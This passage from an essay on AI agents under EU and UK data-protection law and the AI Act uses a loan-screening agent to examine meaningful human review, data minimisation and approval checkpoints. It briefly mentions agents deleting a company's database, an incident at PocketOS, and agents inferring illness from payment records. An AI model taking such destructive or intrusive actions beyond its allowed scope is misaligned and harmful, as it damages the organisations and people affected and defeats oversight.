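Suppose a lender's own agent reads 240 loan applications a day and recommends refusing 40 of them. A clerk confirms each decision and accepts 98% of the recommendations. She has six hours, or 90 seconds per application.

The SCHUFA case involved a score that one company supplied to another. Here the same lender runs the agent and employs the clerk, so the more direct question is whether the clerk really takes part in the decision. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. If the clerk accepts most recommendations, that doesn't prove her role is token, because the agent may usually be right. But if she can see only the recommendation and a button, Article 22 very probably applies.

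AEPD lists what to examine when judging human supervision. For this clerk, the list suggests several changes:

- She can refuse or approve a loan against the recommendation without asking her manager.
- She has training in lending and in the agent's known weaknesses.
- Her bonus doesn't depend on speed or on agreeing with the agent.
- She sees the application and the reasons for the recommendation, and can ask for information the agent didn't consider, such as a letter explaining that an applicant missed payments while in hospital.
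- She has time to use that information.

The last change is the most expensive. The lender could let the agent approve loans alone and send the clerk only the 40 proposed refusals, which would give her nine minutes for each. The approvals would then be fully automated and might need one of the exceptions in Article 22. Some approvals could also harm borrowers who can't afford the loans, so the lender should check a sample of the approvals.

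The AEPD also recommends regularly auditing whether human supervision works. The lender could run such an audit by having the clerk decide some applications before she sees the agent's recommendation. It could also hide details that might bias her, such as an applicant's name or photo, but still show her the financial information she needs.

The lender doesn't have to give the clerk a meaningful role in every case if it accepts that its decisions are automated, relies on a valid exception to Article 22 and provides the required safeguards. But it can't avoid Article 22 by having the clerk approve decisions without considering them. From December 2027, its agent will also count as high-risk under the AI Act, whatever the clerk does.

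### What an agent may read

Two GDPR principles, which also apply in the UK, limit an agent's use of personal data. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the organisation to use only the data necessary for those purposes. Unlike the minimum necessary standard in US health law, data minimisation has no general exception for medical treatment.

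*Data protection and privacy risks*, a January 2026 chapter from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, compares controls on an agent's access to personal data to least privilege. An organisation needs a justifiable reason for the agent to use the data, and can't give it access just because the data might be useful later. The lender's agent may therefore read an applicant's income and debts, but probably not every email she has sent to customer service.

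The lender can also design the task so that the agent reads less. In one of AEPD's examples, an agent has to check whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. AEPD also suggests splitting the work of answering an email into steps. The step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message doesn't need to analyse its content.

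These principles are much harder to apply to an open-ended task. Suppose the lender asks an agent to find out why customers are leaving. The answer might be in complaints, phone transcripts or spending records, but nobody knows which when the agent starts. If the lender defines the purpose as "improving the business", almost any record could seem necessary. The ICO warns about organisations setting purposes this broadly to accommodate general-purpose agents. But a very narrow purpose could prevent the agent from finding the answer.

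The companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at first. Some wanted users to choose its access in advance and extend it as the agent proved reliable, while others preferred wider access from the start because context helps an agent perform better. The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing, which suggests a compromise. The lender's agent could begin with anonymous totals showing which products customers leave. If most of the departing customers had a particular savings account, a manager could then approve access to complaints about that account. The manager would make this decision before the agent read personal data, although frequent requests could cause approval fatigue.

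Access limits can't prevent every misuse, because agents can infer personal information they weren't given. An agent with no access to medical records might work out from pharmacy payments that a customer is ill. The ICO advises organisations to assess this risk before they deploy an agent, and either meet the stricter rules on special category data or restrict such inferences.

An agent's memory can also carry data from one purpose to another. AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent that stores past cases to improve its answers, and asks whether the agent needs to keep the customers' personal data. AEPD recommends separate memories for different purposes, cases or users where appropriate.

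The AEPD gives the same four grounds for an approval checkpoint as Singapore's framework does. It adds that an agent may need approval before it uses credentials from its memory for a critical task. Requiring that approval could help prevent an incident like the one at PocketOS.

### The UK's more permissive rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now generally make significant decisions automatically without relying on a contract, specific legal authority or explicit consent. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and that basis can't be one of the Act's new "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime.

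Stricter conditions remain for decisions based even partly on special category data. These decisions need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or authorised by law. An agent that infers an illness from a customer's spending could therefore turn a permitted automated decision into a prohibited one.

The organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest the decisions, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, the organisation must consider how far profiling determined the decision. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. SCHUFA doesn't bind UK courts because the ruling came after Brexit, though they may take it into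 account.

A UK lender could therefore remove the clerk and let its agent refuse loans alone, with a person available to reconsider refusals that applicants contest. This removes the incentive to employ someone to approve the agent's decisions without reviewing them, but it relies on applicants to notice mistakes and object.

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 people. If a clerk reviews every refusal and catches 14% of the errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, 86 people remain wrongly refused. If instead only ten people contest their refusals and a careful reviewer corrects nine, 91 remain wrongly refused. The two arrangements perform about equally badly, but either could improve a great deal. A more attentive clerk would improve the first, and a clear explanation and a one-click appeal would improve the second by helping more people contest mistaken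 refusals.

| Question | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | GDPR in the EU | UK GDPR since 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What can the agent reach? | Input data must be relevant and representative | Personal data necessary for a specified purpose | Personal data necessary for a specified purpose |
| Which actions need sign-off? | Acting on certain biometric matches, and whatever the provider's instructions require | Significant decisions about people, unless an exception applies | Some significant decisions based on special category data |
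| Who gives it? | Competent people with authority, and two of them for those biometric matches | Someone able to change the decision | Someone whose involvement is meaningful |
| Before or after the act? | Depends on the risk | Before, or on request afterwards under some exceptions | Usually afterwards, on request |
| Who answers for the result? | The provider for the design, the deployer for the use | The organisation that decides, possibly including a score's supplier | The organisation that decides |

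The ICO is updating its guidance to reflect the new law. It says organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. In financial firms, a senior manager may also be personally accountable.

### General agents and the idea of an intended purpose

Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for software that only calculates credit scores, but it is harder to apply to a general office agent, which a user might ask to summarise a meeting and later to rank loan applicants.

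Under the European Commission's draft, whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on how the provider presents it. An agent is high-risk if the provider markets it for almost any work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent screening job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers promote their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

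Providers may respond by excluding all high-risk uses, which would move the burden to their customers. If a bank changes an agent's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the bank takes on the provider's obligations, including the design duties in Article 14. That is fair when the bank deliberately builds a lending tool, but the bank may have little power to redesign another company's agent. It is unclear how the rule would apply if one employee pasted ten loan applications into the agent and asked which applicants looked reliable.

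The bank can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can do. If the office agent can't open loan files or send messages to applicants, employees will find it harder to use it for lending. They could still paste in the information themselves, so the bank would also need to train and monitor them.

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue more broadly that laws take so long to write that they regulate the AI that existed during drafting. They also argue that laws cover too little about agents' tools, access to data for a particular task, and responsibility when several agents work together. This criticism is partly right about Articles 14 and 26, which don't specify which tools an agent may have or when its credentials should expire. But the powers to understand, override and stop a system apply to agents as well as to older software, and detailed rules on credentials would probably become outdated sooner.

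The GDPR also covers some cases that the AI Act may miss, because it depends on what an organisation does with personal data. If the bank lets its office agent decide who gets a loan, Article 22 applies regardless of how the provider markets the agent. Article 22 does not apply when an agent deletes a company's database or opens the wrong valve, because neither is a decision about a person.
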